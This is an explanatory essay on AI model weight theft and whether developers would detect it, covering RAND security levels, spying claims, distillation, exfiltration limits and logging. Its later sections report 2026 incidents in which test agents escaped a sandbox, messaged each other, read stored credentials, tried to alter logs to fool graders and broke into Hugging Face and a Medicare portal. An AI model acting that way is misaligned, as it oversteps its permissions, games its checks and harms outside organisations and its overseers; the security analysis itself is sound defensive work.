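# Why an AI developer might never learn its weights were stolen

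## What it means to steal a model's weights

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it acquires in training, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models on servers they control and sell access to the running model. Weight theft is the unauthorised copying of those numbers, which leaves the developer's own copy intact. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific survey with more than 100 expert contributors, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote that they knew of no confirmed, publicly documented case as of December 2025. This could mean that nobody has managed such a theft, or that somebody has and the owner does not know.

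### What the file contains and why anyone would want it

Current AI models are neural networks, programs that pass information through layers of small, connected processing units. Each connection has a strength. In training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths whenever the network makes mistakes. The final strengths are the model's weights. The weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, fill terabytes of storage, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND.

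Most of the money goes into producing a model's weights, and comparatively little into using them. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), or about 750 words. At that price, GPT-4's training budget would have bought more than 15 trillion tokens of output. These figures are old, and a single task now uses more computing because newer "reasoning" models write out long intermediate steps before they answer. But leading models still cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and a thief gets the weights without spending that money.

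The thief also escapes supervision. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026), the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos compares a model to a helper. Some companies control every interaction you have with the helper, while other helpers "you just get to take home". When Anthropic found customers using its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development, it could ban and report the accounts because Claude runs on a system the company oversees. It couldn't do this to somebody running a copy elsewhere. That person could also retrain the model to drop its safeguards and, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns, redistribute the unconstrained version at scale.

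### What the thief still lacks

To use stolen weights, which are only a file of numbers, a thief also needs the architecture (the plan of layers and connections into which the numbers fit) and the serving software that loads the weights and produces answers. In a forum thread, *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, one contributor guessed that rebuilding a model from the numbers alone might take anything from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many novel features the architecture had. That range is too wide to show how much of an obstacle a missing architecture would be. The same contributor thought the scenario unrealistic anyway, since thieves who reached the weights could probably take important parts of the code as well. RAND similarly argues that the architecture is a much smaller piece of information than the weights,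 that many more employees need to know it, and that it is harder to protect.

Chips limit how widely a thief can use the model. Running a few copies for a closed research group takes far less hardware than serving millions of people. The thief would also have to build the rest of the product, since the weights provide only the model. Bengio and colleagues classify GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system, which combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access.

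A model's weights are distinct from its training recipe, the methods, data choices and settings that produced them, although the weights can reveal some of it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up to its 2024 report, explains that stolen weights give a thief "immediate, deployable capability", while a stolen recipe lets a thief build model after model, but only if they already have the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out.

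The thief has only the model as it was on the day it was copied, while the developer keeps improving its own. How quickly the copy loses its value depends on what the thief wants it for. Bengio and colleagues put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight models, whose weights are published for download. A thief interested only in general performance could therefore have waited about a year and downloaded something comparable for free. *AI Security Priorities* describes theft as erasing "potentially years" of technological advantage, which looks high while open-weight models remain this close behind. The copy stays useful for misuse, though, because a model that can help someone build a weapon keeps that ability after its successor appears.

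### Why a copy leaves no gap

Someone who steals a model's weights by copying them leaves the original file in place and unaltered, and the developer's service keeps running, so nothing is missing or broken to alert the developer. The trade publication SecurityWeek, covering RAND's work in 2024, wrote, "Weights could be stolen and misused without anyone being aware." That is a claim about what is possible, and it leaves open how often a developer's monitoring would catch the copying in progress.

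The developer also cannot take the copy back. A copied model needs nothing from its developer once it runs on the holder's own machines, unlike a stolen bank card, which stops working when the bank cancels it.

Open-weight releases show how this plays out, since there the developer hands out copies on purpose. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists among the distinctive properties of such models that the developer can neither rescind access nor monitor use. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues consider that a significant barrier to casual misusers. Anyone who has already saved the file keeps it. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. (Bengio and colleagues evidently do not count those leaks as theft.)

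A developer that publishes its model's weights knows that copies exist and can plan accordingly, but a developer that doesn't know its weights were stolen goes on making decisions about security, pricing and safety as though it had the only copy. Discovering the theft would not undo the loss, but it would let the developer fix the security flaw, warn the government and stop relying on safeguards that somebody else may have removed.

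### Four ways to find out

A thief who copies the weights leaves the originals in place, so the developer has to learn of the theft some other way. The obvious sources are its own records, such as access logs, alerts about unusual transfers and the results of an internal investigation. These can reveal exfiltration, the unauthorised movement of data out of an organisation's systems, while it is still happening. The developer doesn't control the other sources and can't rely on them to reveal a theft in progress.

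A stolen copy may also surface when someone posts the file online or a rival sells a product that runs on it. An outsider may then recognise the model, perhaps by its fingerprint. A fingerprint is a measurable trait, natural or planted, that helps show whether one model derives from another.

A developer could also learn of a theft that left no usable trace there from a defector, an informant in the thief's organisation or a spy agency reading the thief's messages. This information would come largely through governments, which, as Bengio and colleagues point out, have classified threat intelligence that AI companies lack. A government could therefore know about a theft before the developer does, and have reasons to keep it secret.

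The remaining possibility is that the thief discloses the theft, by demanding a ransom, offering the weights for sale, boasting or confessing in court.

A developer could learn of a theft from its own records, from spies, from a copy that surfaces, or from the thief's voluntary disclosure. The detection probability of a theft is the chance that, had the theft happened, at least one of these four routes would have produced a signal by now. That probability depends on what the thief plans to do with the weights. A criminal who wants money has to approach somebody, which can reveal the theft. If a state runs the model in a closed facility and tells nobody, only the developer's records and spies are left to reveal it.

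### RAND's ranking of attackers and defences

RAND's 2024 report provided terms for describing different kinds of thief. It sorted operations against AI developers into five "operational capacities", OC1 to OC5, and defined a security level for each, SL1 to SL5. The report drew on interviews with 32 experts and a catalogue of 38 attack methods.

| Attacker | Rough scale of the operation | Matching defence |
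|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 can likely thwart such attempts |
| OC2, opportunistic professionals | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 can likely thwart most of them |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | SL3 can likely thwart them |
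| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | SL4 can likely thwart most of them |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, with access built up over decades | SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them |

The wording in the last row is deliberately weaker because RAND's experts agreed much less about what the strongest states can do than about what hobbyists and criminals can do. The third row awkwardly combines disgruntled researchers with criminal syndicates. A disgruntled researcher has little money and no hacking infrastructure, but may already have permission to open the systems that a syndicate would spend months trying to enter. RAND grouped the two because defending against either costs about the same.

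RAND's security levels rate how well a system thwarts theft, not how likely a developer is to notice a theft that succeeds. The two are related, since the measures RAND lists include an access log or audit trail at SL1 and automated anomaly detection at SL3. But RAND gives no figure for how likely a company at SL3 is to notice an OC5 operation. It does report that many of the national security experts it consulted said the public never learned of the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew about.

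Later work has kept this scale and added to it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, writing in July 2026, leave the 2024 definitions unchanged but rename the levels "weight security levels". They add five "insight security levels" for protecting know-how, which is spread across code, documents and people's heads. Other work focuses on reaching the top level, SL5. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who was lead author on the 2024 report, calls for a national programme to reach it. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a group of more than 50 participants, from AI laboratories to chip suppliers, who are drafting a roadmap and a standard. SL5 remains a goal, and Bengio and colleagues cite research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

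### Theft and its look-alikes

If a rival's model behaves suspiciously like the developer's own, theft is one of several possible explanations. Weight theft means copying the model's weights. In distillation, the rival sends the developer's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The rival might also have obtained the training recipe, which covers how to choose the training data and how to train on it. In convergent training, two developers use similar data and the same published methods, so their models behave alike although neither has had access to the other's weights.

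In AI, distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher". Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated by a stronger one. RAND's 2024 catalogue counted distillation among the ways to attack a model's weights, but the distinction between distilling a model and stealing its weights matters for detection, because someone who distils a closed model usually has to send requests to the developer's own service. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Accuses Kimi Operator China's Moonshot AI Of Copying AI Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that OpenAI identified a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, which began at low volume on July 1 and surged later that month. OpenAI attributed a core cluster of the activity to individuals associated with the Chinese company Moonshot AI. By OpenAI's account,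 the operators compromised no database. They had to keep sending requests to OpenAI's service, where OpenAI could observe them, whereas someone who had stolen the weights would not need to use the service.

A training recipe can be stolen by simpler means than a model's weights. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that in October 2026 the US Justice Department charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. The charge remains an allegation. A recorder in the right room could capture someone explaining a training recipe, but it could not capture terabytes of weights. A competitor who learned the recipe this way could build a similar model without access to the original weights.

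Convergent training requires no wrongdoing. Developers read the same papers and often gather their training data from the same public sources. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that some innovations give their inventors an advantage of only weeks. Two models may therefore share many behaviors for innocent reasons, so resemblance alone is weak evidence of copying.

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a resemblance supports one explanation over another. It is the probability of the evidence if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. If an odd misprint would appear in a copied dictionary nine times in ten and in an independent one once in a thousand, the misprint has a ratio of 900 in favour of copying. A matching definition of "cat" is about equally probable either way, so its ratio is near 1 and it favours neither explanation.

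## Four views on whether a developer would find out

AI security researchers disagree about whether a developer would learn that somebody had copied its weights. Some expect the developer to discover any useful theft, because a thief who publishes or sells the model gives its owner a chance to test it. Others believe that foreign spies already work inside the leading laboratories. Sceptics reply that nobody has documented the theft of a frontier model's weights and that rivals have other ways to catch up. Some researchers leave the question open and ask what a developer or a government should do without knowing the answer.

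### A useful theft would come to light

In the blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Dave Banerjee imagines a state that steals a model and then publishes the weights or sells access to the model online. He thinks the developer "could easily figure out" whether the model was its own. One way is to train the model in advance to react in a peculiar way to a secret passphrase and behave normally otherwise. If a suspicious model turns up, the developer can enter the passphrase and check for that reaction, which an unrelated model would be unlikely to show.

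The trap works only if the developer can send the suspected model a message, so the argument also depends on the thief letting outsiders use the copy. There are decent reasons to expect this. A company that stole a model for money or prestige would have to sell it or show it off. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, his testimony to a US congressional commission, Andrew Lohn (2026) describes Chinese AI companies as competing for reach by offering free models that are good enough for many purposes. A company that wants reach has to publish its models, and anyone can then download and examine them.

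A security official at one American laboratory seems to have relied on this reasoning. According to The Washington Times (2024), the official told a colleague that the laboratory wasn't worried about Chinese theft because no model resembling its own had appeared in China. The account is third-hand. The newspaper got it from Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI, who had heard it from an insider and took it as a sign of ignorance. His brother Jeremie, the firm's chief executive, was puzzled that laboratories expected thieves to display stolen work on public leaderboards.

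Banerjee's list of motives gives the brothers some support. He doubts that a state would make money by selling access, since a country such as Russia lacks the chips to undercut OpenAI on price. He also thinks a state is unlikely to publish the weights, because it would suffer diplomatically once the world knew of the theft. Laboratories would then tighten their security, so the thief might get only "one chance" (though Banerjee adds that he wouldn't be surprised if there were many). He does see value in stealing an unreleased model that speeds up AI research. In his hypothetical, a lagging country steals an unreleased GPT-8 and uses it to make its own research five times as fast. Outsiders might notice that the country's AI had improved, but they would have no copy to test. Banerjee's test therefore supports only the claim that a developer could recognise a copy if the thief chose to expose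 it.

### The laboratories already have spies

Harris and Harris (2025) make the pessimistic case in *America's Superintelligence Project*, published in April 2025. After a year of work and more than 100 interviews, they concluded that the Chinese Communist Party had "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American laboratory. They cite a former defence official with long experience of counterintelligence who gave the same assessment. They also explain why recruiting spies might be easy. A senior researcher told them that well over half of the researchers at frontier laboratories come from abroad and that a "pretty high portion" are Chinese nationals. Intelligence professionals told them that China puts pressure on such people, and that it might begin by limiting a relative's healthcare or career prospects in China and later seize assets or imprison family members.

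Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a similar complaint the year before. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his manifesto *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that labs could barely keep out amateurs with ready-made hacking tools, let alone China's Ministry of State Security. He worried less about the models of the day ("who cares if GPT-4 weights are stolen") than about the far more powerful ones he expected to follow.

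In October 2026 Jacob Coxon told the podcast host Patrick Bet-David that China already had spies at OpenAI and Anthropic. Bet-David asked how sure he was, and Coxon answered 90%, as NDTV reported in *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of data, and had resigned from Anthropic in September.

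His evidence was limited. According to Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de OpenAI y Anthropic dijo estar “90% seguro”* (2026), he said people inside the companies talked about spies, sometimes as a joke, although he considered it serious. He also said the companies ran no background checks on their staff. He didn't name any spies, said he didn't want a witch hunt and acknowledged he wasn't a specialist in security procedures.

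A former employee can report office talk and lax hiring but is unlikely to know which colleagues report to Beijing. Poor vetting makes spies easier to place, and the joking suggests that other employees share the suspicion, but neither supports an estimate close to 90%. Harris and Harris had heard a similar joke by early 2024 from a researcher whose colleagues called their employer "the leading Chinese AI lab" because spies were probably watching everything. Both accounts repeat an industry joke, so they aren't independent evidence of spying.

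Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy and cybersecurity, called Coxon's claim irresponsible, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, which cited the South China Morning Post. The accusation affects many people, since the think tank MacroPolo counts researchers from China as 38% of the top AI specialists working in the United States, compared with 37% for Americans. Coxon expected Chinese citizens to be banned from such jobs, which he found a little sad because they were his friends. Triolo's objection is a good reason to want better evidence before anyone makes the accusation in public, but it doesn't settle whether the spies are there.

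The companies don't dismiss the danger either. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warned investors in the filing that someone might take a job there under a false identity to reach proprietary data, or that outsiders might pressure employees into sharing it. Companies routinely list many risks in these filings, so although Anthropic evidently considers this kind of theft possible, the warning doesn't mean that it has happened.

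### From a spy to a copied model

A spy can work at an AI company for years without getting access to the weights. Harris and Harris advise the US government to assume that China knows every algorithmic secret American laboratories know, including much of what goes into a training recipe. One expert can explain some of those secrets to another in ten minutes, but a spy who wants the weights needs access to the system that holds them and a way to move terabytes of data out of it. A former intelligence official told Harris and Harris about non-public cases in which unpublished Google research reached China and became widely available to university students there. The official didn't say that any weights were taken in those cases.

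During an earlier investigation, which ended in early 2024, laboratory insiders told the brothers that state attackers were "regularly" stealing the weights of leading models. This is the pessimists' most direct claim, but the brothers don't name a laboratory, model or witness, or give a date.

They also spoke to a former OpenAI researcher who described two security flaws. One could give users access to the weights of the company's most valuable model. The other would have let any employee move weights off the company's servers undetected. He said security teams and managers knew about both flaws and left them unaddressed for months. Perrigo's TIME article, *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, quotes OpenAI's reply that it was unclear what the claims referred to and that they "appear outdated". If the researcher was right, someone could have stolen weights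 during those months. Nobody has shown that anyone did, but OpenAI's records from that period may not be enough to rule it out.

Perrigo also mentions one actual theft that the brothers learned of, in which attackers attacked a top American technology company's AI data centre and stole intellectual property. The stolen property could have been weights, chip designs or something else.

Commentators have tended to overlook this gap. A writer for War on the Rocks, summarising the Gladstone findings, concluded that Chinese intelligence probably already has access to valuable intellectual property, "including model weights and architectures". NDTV likewise presented Coxon's spies as a way to steal models covertly "at any time". According to Antena 3, Coxon himself said only that China could step in and take American advances whenever it liked.

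Whether insiders can access the weights matters more than whether the developer employs them. An earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy, quoted in *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, separated insiders who had no access to the systems that process model weights from insiders who had it or could request it. Anthropic promised controls against the first group. It placed "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" outside the scope of its ASL-3 security standard. Anthropic therefore did not then claim it could stop an employee with access to the weights who secretly worked for a foreign state.

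In the newsletter *AI #192*, thezvi reports that security testers have since broken into Anthropic's Slack, its internal messaging system, through flaws in other companies' software. An intruder who read those messages might learn a good deal about how Anthropic trains its models but would still not have the weights.

Some simple arithmetic shows how little Coxon's figure settles. The chance that a spy has taken the weights unnoticed is the chance that there is a spy, times the chance that a spy who is there can reach the weights, times the chance that a spy who can reach them copies them without getting caught. Take 90% for the first number and invent the others. If each is 30%, the result is about 8%. If each is 80%, it is about 58%. Coxon offered no estimate for either of the numbers that make the difference. (Hackers might also get in without any help from an employee, which would push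 the total up.)

### Rivals have other ways to catch up

Sceptics begin by pointing out that Bengio and colleagues could find no confirmed theft in the public record as of December 2025. The main reason to suspect one anyway is how well Chinese models perform. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the best of them about six and a half months behind American models, although the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI. Stolen weights would explain why the gap in performance is so small.

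So would several other things. According to 80,000 Hours, more than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their undergraduate degrees in China, and more and more of them stay there to work. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose model alarmed American investors in early 2025, found ways to do more with fewer chips. Chinese companies have also smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of American chips, as Lohn told the commission.

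The evidence for distillation is much better than the evidence for weight theft. In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security. The US government made its own accusation in April, reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). By September, three American agencies were accusing six China-based companies of extracting capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). China calls distillation a common industry practice.

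American officials often call distillation theft, which adds to the confusion. Antena 3 reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, described distillation as the technical word for stealing and copying American models. When an official says China is stealing American AI, a listener may reasonably think of stolen weights when the official means distillation through fake accounts. Even Coxon credits distillation with a significant part of China's progress.

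These campaigns are also weak evidence against weight theft. A company that had Claude's weights could run the model on its own machines and wouldn't need 24,000 fraudulent accounts to query it. If Beijing had stolen the weights and passed them to DeepSeek, the company could have generated its training examples without Anthropic noticing. But the campaigns suggest only that the companies don't have the weights. An intelligence service might keep stolen weights for its own hackers and analysts without telling the companies, which would go on distilling.

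A clean record is also weak evidence about the future. Lohn thinks China had limited reasons to steal AI until recently, partly because its government distrusts foreign technology that others could cut off or tamper with. He saw this changing by April 2026. Anthropic had built Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities, but hadn't made it generally available. If China wanted to know what Mythos could do, Lohn said, "they have to steal it". The companies building such systems also hold thousands of newly discovered software vulnerabilities, which would interest an intelligence service more than a chatbot would.

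### Planning without an answer

Security researchers seldom say outright that nobody can establish whether a theft took place, but some reason as though nobody can. Lohn comes closest to this view. He leaves open how much of China's AI progress "is, or is not, the result of theft", but still recommends mandatory security standards, or at least mandatory breach reporting, and more sharing of threat information between developers and intelligence agencies. He also wants Congress to demand assurances that developers can protect their technology before helping them with energy, finance or regulation. Developers would then have to show that China would struggle to get their weights, without anyone having to prove that China already has them.

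There are good reasons for this attitude. Harris and Harris point out that the evidence that might reveal a theft is split between laboratories, which don't hear about the full range of threats they face, and the government, which doesn't know how capable the laboratories' latest models are. Better logging wouldn't fully solve the problem, because it can't recover what nobody recorded at the time. A company with excellent monitoring today may still be unable to rule out that someone copied its weights two years ago.

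Harris and Harris prefer to assume the worst, at least about algorithmic secrets. This is simple and guards against complacency, but a developer that treats every possible theft as certain can't decide which of its models most needs protection, or tell whether last year's precautions made any difference. Planning on a probability avoids this problem, but someone has to estimate the probability, and Coxon's interview shows how easily a person can produce a number without a method.

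### Where the views part

People disagree partly about what a developer's own systems would record. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a recent case that could support either side. A few contractors at outside firms exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential for sending requests to Anthropic's models, and used models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks and, for about two of them, gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026, contained the problem within 90 minutes, and reported that nobody had taken any weights. An optimist could stress that Anthropic was able to trace what the intruders had and hadn't reached, while a pessimist could respond that without a tip, a developer might not know to investigate.

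Banerjee's passphrase has a different problem, because an effective test gives the thief a reason to keep the model where the developer can't test it. Lohn notes that the Chinese have probably read the American studies in which researchers planted hidden triggers in a model with just 250 documents. A state that expects a trap can avoid it by never letting outsiders use the copy. As developers get better at recognising their models, they should therefore expect to see fewer stolen ones in public. A spy agency looking for software vulnerabilities could accept that restriction more easily than a company that needs customers.

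If the thief stays quiet, discovery depends largely on people who know about the theft and talk. An American intelligence official evidently learned that the leaked Google research had reached China, which gives some reason for hope, but that hope is limited because the cases stayed secret.

The security official in the Washington Times story treated the absence of a Chinese look-alike as proof that nothing had been stolen. Jeremie Harris thought it proved nothing, because a competent thief wouldn't show off. The strength of the official's inference depends on how often thieves publish what they steal, which neither man had a way of measuring.

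People who worry about theft disagree about the remedy. Coxon wants stricter vetting and expects a ban on Chinese citizens. Harris and Harris want intensive checks, but also a faster way to clear foreign researchers for sensitive work, because so much of the talent comes from abroad. Lohn takes Chinese acquisition of American AI just as seriously, but wants the United States to admit more foreign students and give skilled people reasons to stay, because China can recruit any researcher the United States drives away.

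## Whether the developer's own records would show the theft

A developer's access logs list which accounts opened which files and when. Network records show how much data left the company's systems and where it went. Account records might show an employee logging in at an unusual hour, or a new administrator nobody remembers appointing. A theft could leave traces in any of these records, but the developer would learn of it from them only if someone read the traces before they were deleted and could distinguish them from ordinary work.

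### Why copying can look like ordinary work

Developers often copy their own weights. Every group of machines that serves a model needs a copy, and researchers save intermediate versions, known as checkpoints, during training. An access log therefore contains many legitimate reads of the same files, and a thief's read may not look unusual among them.

A developer may not know where all the copies of its weights are. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long computer tasks on their own) escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into the hosting site Hugging Face. OpenAI then began locking down the research model that had done most of the damage. According to its technical report on the incident, staff had reported that every workload using that family of models was shut down by July 23, but on July 29 they found another checkpoint still in light use. The whole company was working on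 the response at the time, so a forgotten copy could presumably go unnoticed for much longer when there is no incident to investigate.

Most people who use a model don't need to read the whole weights file, so RAND suggests giving them an interface that lets them run the model without copying it. Requests for the full weights then become rare enough to investigate, which makes the logs easier to read. Anthropic also requires two people to authorise access to the weights, so a dishonest employee has to deceive or recruit a colleague. Neither measure deals fully with someone whose job includes moving weights, since a theft by that person would appear in the log as authorised work.

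Logs are even less useful when several users share a credential, because an entry shows that the credential was used but not who used it. Before the July incident, many of OpenAI's research workloads used the same credential to reach a service that supplied software packages.

Some of the evidence may also be in a cloud provider's records. Developers rent computers from these providers, whose staff can have physical access to the machines that process the weights without having permission to read the weights. The provider keeps its own records of who entered the building or serviced a machine, and the developer may have to ask for them. Companies routinely delete old logs to save storage, so the records may be gone by the time the developer asks.

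An intruder with enough control over a system can also alter its records. OpenAI found that the models involved in the July incident had sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their own outputs and message logs to fool the software that graded them. None of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors saw, which is a good reason to keep records out of reach of whoever they describe. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including sensor credentials from the company's security monitoring tool. Reading a credential doesn't switch the tool off, but a developer can't assume that an intruder who gets that far won't tamper with the monitoring.

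### How long terabytes take to leave

The size of the file helps the developer, because copying it can take hours. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters, or individual weights, takes up 2.8 terabytes if each parameter is stored in one byte. At eight bits to a byte, that is 22.4 trillion bits, which would take about 6.2 hours to move over a connection that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) a second. If each parameter is stored in two bytes, the transfer takes about 12.4 hours.

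A six-hour transfer can finish overnight, so a developer that reviewed its network records each morning would learn of the theft only after the weights had been copied. An automatic alarm has a much better chance of detecting the transfer in progress, and the developer can improve that chance by capping the speed of outgoing traffic. At 10 megabits a second, a hundredth of the speed in the example, the same file would take about 26 days to send.

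Anthropic has adopted "preliminary" limits on the rate at which data can leave the secure environments where its weights reside, according to its *Activating ASL-3 Protections*. Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, dates the announcement to May 22, 2025. The company's systems can block suspicious traffic when they detect unusual bandwidth use. Anthropic expects the limits to eventually be low enough that a thief would find it very difficult to finish stealing the weights before being detected, even after otherwise compromising much of the company's network.

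Such a limit is attractive because it doesn't depend on recognising the thief. A trusted employee with an approved login has to move as many bytes as a foreign hacker. Anthropic says working on the limit also forced it to find out how data was leaving its internal systems, which improved its ability to detect and respond to intrusions generally.

But a cap on outgoing data has to cover every connection. On July 9, OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet, and the agent then got out through the software-package service, which had its own connection. The agent wasn't carrying any weights, but a cap that missed such a connection would fail in the same way. A developer can't just take the machines offline either, because, as RAND points out, a commercial model has to be online to answer its customers. Developers also have to move weights between their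 own data centres, so some connections must carry terabytes, and monitoring on those connections has to distinguish approved transfers from theft.

Outsiders can't work out how much protection the limits give, because companies don't publish the sizes of their closed models. RAND relied on an outside estimate when it put GPT-4 "in the terabytes." Calculating the transfer time requires both the model's size and the rate at which traffic is capped, and Anthropic's announcement gives neither. The 6.2-hour figure above is only illustrative and may be well off for any particular Claude or GPT model.

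### What OpenAI noticed in the summer of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face shows in unusual detail how a leading developer responds to warnings from its own systems. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. Instead of working through the test, the agents went looking for the answers.

The warnings began weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Around May 26, an OpenAI team saw an agent leaving messages for other agents, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to the hacking test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop. Then the agents' heavy activity knocked the software-package service offline. Responders investigated on July 5 and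 found that someone had gained administrator-level control of the service. They took it down, blocked the routes they knew about and let the tests resume on July 7. The leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet grasp the significance of the agents' messages. Agents were back on the internet by July 8 and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13.

When Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had been attacked, OpenAI still didn't know that its own agents were responsible. The next day it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was affected. A new alert on July 19 led OpenAI to start another investigation, which at first seemed unrelated to Hugging Face. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and offered them to Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face answered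 that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with the attack. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, this exchange was when OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

OpenAI therefore had an alert two weeks before the attack and misjudged it. It admits that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. In a theft of weights, the eight days between the alert of June 27 and the shutdown of July 5 would have been long enough to copy the 2.8-terabyte model out about 30 times over a 1-gigabit connection. OpenAI also had help from Hugging Face, which had noticed the intrusion, announced it and kept evidence that OpenAI could compare with its own. A developer whose weights are stolen may not get such help, because there may be no other victim.

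The second incident took longer to discover. On June 18 (June 19 in Australia), an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, nearly eight weeks later, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On September 10, it emailed the responsible Australian agency. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

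Australia had missed the breach as well. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would look at why government systems failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). But OpenAI had kept its records, and when its staff finally searched them, they could tell the Australians which kinds of files the agent had read and that it had created a small test file on the server. Good logs can let a developer find out later about a breach it missed at the time, provided it searches them.

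Anthropic's Claude models broke into outside organisations during hacking tests as early as April 2026, but the company found out only in July, when it audited 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, said Anthropic found the hacks "because they started looking for them" (Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*).

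None of these incidents was a theft of weights. The agents were mostly sending out requests and collecting information. One private file they took from a Hugging Face user's account was 731 megabytes, less than a three-thousandth of the size of the model in the example above. An alarm set to detect transfers of terabytes would have had little to react to, so OpenAI's slowness doesn't show that it would miss a transfer that large. The agents were also working in a research environment, whereas OpenAI says its monitoring of models' reasoning had previously concentrated on internal coding tools. It may well guard the systems that store its best weights more closely.

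On the other hand, the agents were conspicuous. They crashed a service, and OpenAI found little evidence that they were trying to hide from human reviewers, as opposed to automated graders. A spy would try to hide from both. OpenAI could also read the agents' written reasoning, where they were quite open about trying to cheat, while investigators would have no such record of a human thief's thinking.

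### What developers now claim

OpenAI has promised faster detection since the attack. It is extending automated monitoring of its models' reasoning and actions, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If it worked as quickly against a theft of weights, a thief with a 1-gigabit connection would have about 16% of the 2.8-terabyte file after an hour. But much of the system works by reading what a model writes as it reasons, and that wouldn't detect a person using a stolen password.

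Other parts of OpenAI's plan address theft more directly. The company is adding detection of exfiltration and of unusual data volumes on approved connections, as well as "deception-based tripwires". These are decoys, such as fake credentials, that nobody has a legitimate reason to touch. Any use of one is suspicious, so they avoid the problem of telling a thief from a colleague.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company's newest model, Astra, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, and that it needs stronger safeguards during development. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI is particularly emphasizing the encryption that protects Astra's weights. A thief who copies an encrypted file also needs the key, and a request for the key gives the developer another event to log. But the model ordinarily can't run on encrypted weights,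 so the machines that decrypt them need protection too.

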